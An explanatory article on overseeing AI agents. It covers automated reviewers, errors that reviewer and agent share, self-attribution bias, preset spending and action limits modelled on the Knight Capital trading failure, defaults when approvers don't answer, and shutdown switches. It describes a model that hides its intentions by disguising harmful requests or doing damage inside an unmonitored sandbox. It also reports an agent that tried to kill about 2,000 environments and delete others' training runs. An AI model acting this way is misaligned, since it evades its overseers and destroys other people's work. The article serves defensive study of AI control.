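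The companies tested their own products on different actions, so the table can't show which reviewer is best. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not defend against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor.

### When the reviewer and the agent make the same mistake

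An automated reviewer adds little if it fails on the same cases as the agent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% do.

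Choosing a reviewer from a different company may not solve this. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models, using signals inside the models as well as their answers. By one internal measure, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family. The models judged fixed statements rather than an agent's actions, so the exact figures may not carry over.

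Separating the reviewer from the agent's conversation has clearer benefits. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same actions both in the conversation where each action had appeared and in a new one. Models tended to rate actions as safer in the original conversation, especially when they had just produced the action themselves. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve unsafe code. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code did not by itself cause the bias. Anthropic and OpenAI give the decision to a separate reviewer, which should avoid much of this problem.

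A separate reviewer is not necessarily competent. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of AI-written code, half of which were wrong. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because finding a subtle fault in code is harder than recognising a command that deletes a database. But they suggest that an automated reviewer is a poor substitute for someone who knows what the software is supposed to do.

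Reviews by two different models may catch more errors than two reviews by the same model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs written by a Claude model. One review by that Claude model in a new session and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the Claude model. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

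### Knight Capital and limits that nobody enforced

A preset limit doesn't depend on a model's judgement. If a company caps an agent's spending at $5,000 a day, software can refuse any payment that would exceed the cap without judging whether it is a good idea. Stock markets have relied on such limits for years, because trading programs act too fast for people to approve each order.

On 1 August 2012, a fault in the trading software of Knight Capital, an American brokerage, cost the firm more than $460 million. The program that sent its orders to exchanges could no longer detect when they had been filled, so it kept sending more. UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* reports that it sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight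 Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the error pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

Advisor.ca reports that before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts.

Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no software enforced it. Staff had installed new code correctly on seven servers but missed an eighth, and that server was causing the fault. When they rolled back the new code on the seven, those servers developed the same fault. An organisation that relies on rollback should therefore test it before an emergency.

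The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, already had a rule against this. The market access rule, 15c3-5, requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits (Federal Register, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010). The SEC (2013) found that Knight had not built adequate safeguards, and the firm paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule.

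Under the rule, people make the decisions that need judgement. According to Mondaq, each firm chooses its own limits using what the SEC's staff call "reasonable business judgment". Every year, the firm must review its controls and its chief executive must certify that they comply. A broker may use another company's risk software, but National Law Review notes that the broker must check the software and keep exclusive control of it. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be to put the limits in a system that the agent can't change.

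American exchanges also have market-wide circuit breakers, which they introduced after the crash of 1987. Trading in all shares normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, trading ends for the day. The breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. They could not have helped Knight, because one firm's losses do not trigger them.

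| Control | What people decide beforehand | What the machine enforces | A version for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital limit | How much the firm can afford to lose | It rejects orders that would exceed the limit | A daily spending cap |
| Order check | The largest size and the acceptable range of prices | It rejects orders outside the range | A maximum payment and a list of approved payees |
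| Circuit breaker | How large a fall justifies a halt | It stops all trading for a set time | A halt for every agent when errors or complaints jump |

### Applying limits to agents

Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds. The shop caps each refund at $100, the rate at ten a minute and the total at $5,000 a day. It also limits refunds to orders from the past 30 days. If the agent starts refunding every customer, the first two caps limit the loss to $1,000 a minute. At that rate, the daily cap stops the refunds after five minutes, even if nobody has noticed. The shop can then cancel any refunds that the bank has not yet processed.

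Limits like these could also restrain actions that don't involve money. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 machine environments and prepared deletions that would have destroyed other people's training runs. The automated reviewer blocked the attempt. A cap of 20 environments at a time would have reduced the damage if the reviewer had failed.

But preset limits are harder to apply to AI agents than to trading. A broker can add up its risk in dollars, while an agent may send messages, change files and grant access, which have no common unit. One email can leak a company's most valuable secret without exceeding a cap on the number of emails. A broker's orders also pass through a few known connections, where software can count them. An agent may have many ways to get the same result, and if it uses one that the software doesn't monitor, the total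 will be wrong.

Halting an agent can also be more dangerous than halting trades. During a 15-minute halt, investors still own their shares. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system could leave each system with only some of the patients' records. The designer needs to specify safe stopping points in advance, such as the end of each patient's record.

### When nobody answers

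If an approver doesn't respond, the software can block the action, let it go ahead, or sometimes take a temporary, easily reversed step called a holding action. The action awaiting approval might be paying a supplier $9,000, isolating a hospital computer that may be under attack, or disconnecting an overloaded power line.

| | Block the action | Let it go ahead | Take a holding action |
|---|---|---|---|
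| Payment | The supplier waits for its money | A fraudster may receive $9,000 | Reserve the money until the next working day |
| Containment | The attack may spread | Nurses may lose access to records | Cut the computer's connections to everything except the prescription system for 30 minutes |
| Power line | The line may overheat and fail | Its load may move to other lines and overload them | Reduce the load by a small, tested amount |

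Blocking the payment is usually best, since a late payment costs much less than a stolen one. For containment, the best choice depends on how likely the attack is to be real, as the earlier model of the harm from waiting shows, but partial isolation may avoid most of the harm from both a real attack and a false alarm.

Neither blocking nor continuing is reliably safe for the power line. A good holding action depends on the state of the grid, so engineers have to work it out and test it in advance. The grid's conventional protection equipment, which disconnects lines at fixed limits, should keep working whatever the AI system does.

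The hospital should also decide in advance whether the software will extend the partial isolation, lift it or isolate the computer fully if nobody has answered when the 30 minutes are up. It should have the software call a second person well before that deadline.

Coding agents usually block an action when no decision arrives. If Anthropic's reviewer fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026) describes the same default for Codex. OpenAI's documentation adds that the agent is told that a timeout alone does not prove that the action is unsafe. This default suits programming tasks, where denying a command usually only causes a delay.

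### The power to stop a running system

Even with limits and reviewers in place, someone may have to shut down a system that is doing harm in a way nobody foresaw. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. The draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

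In October 2026, The Next Web reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants companies to treat an advanced AI model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised (*Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). He argues that an authorised person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task.

The two proposals protect against different failures. A model trained to accept shutdown may not accept it in a situation that its training did not cover. A company can guard against this with a switch that works without the model's cooperation, such as one that cancels the model's passwords and cuts its network connection. But a switch helps only if someone uses it in time. Knight's staff were at work and had the authority to stop trading, yet the orders continued for 45 minutes.

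The person who can stop the system needs an alarm that they have to answer, unlike Knight's 97 emails, and a record that the agent can't alter. They also need to know what normal activity looks like, what will break if they stop the system, and that their employer won't punish them for a false alarm. If 1,000 agents each take ten actions an hour, they will take about 830 actions in the five minutes a person might need to read an alarm and decide. An automatic halt that a person can lift is therefore safer than a manual one, as long as stopping does little harm.

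### Does approving the limits count as human approval?

There is a good case that setting a limit in advance counts as human approval. A shop manager who sets a $5,000 daily cap on refunds has decided how much the shop may lose and can answer for that choice. This may be a more careful decision than clicking "approve" 500 times. The FDA accepts a similar arrangement when it approves a plan for future changes to a medical device.

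The argument against preset limits is that nobody considers the particular action. A manager who has approved a category of refunds doesn't know that one of them went to a thief. A preset limit also can't meet a legal or organisational requirement that a person judge each case. A Californian insurer, for example, can't satisfy the law by having a physician approve a rule for denying treatment, because a clinician has to consider each patient's circumstances.

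Approving limits should therefore count as human approval only when the approver understands the worst result the limits allow and has the authority to accept it for everyone it could affect. A cap on refunds can meet this test because the manager can work out the largest possible loss and the shop will bear it. Switching on an automated reviewer usually can't meet it on its own, because nobody can say in advance which dangerous actions the reviewer will miss or how much damage those actions will do. An organisation that wants to treat switching on an automated reviewer as human approval needs to put hard limits around it, so that the person who signs knows what they are accepting.
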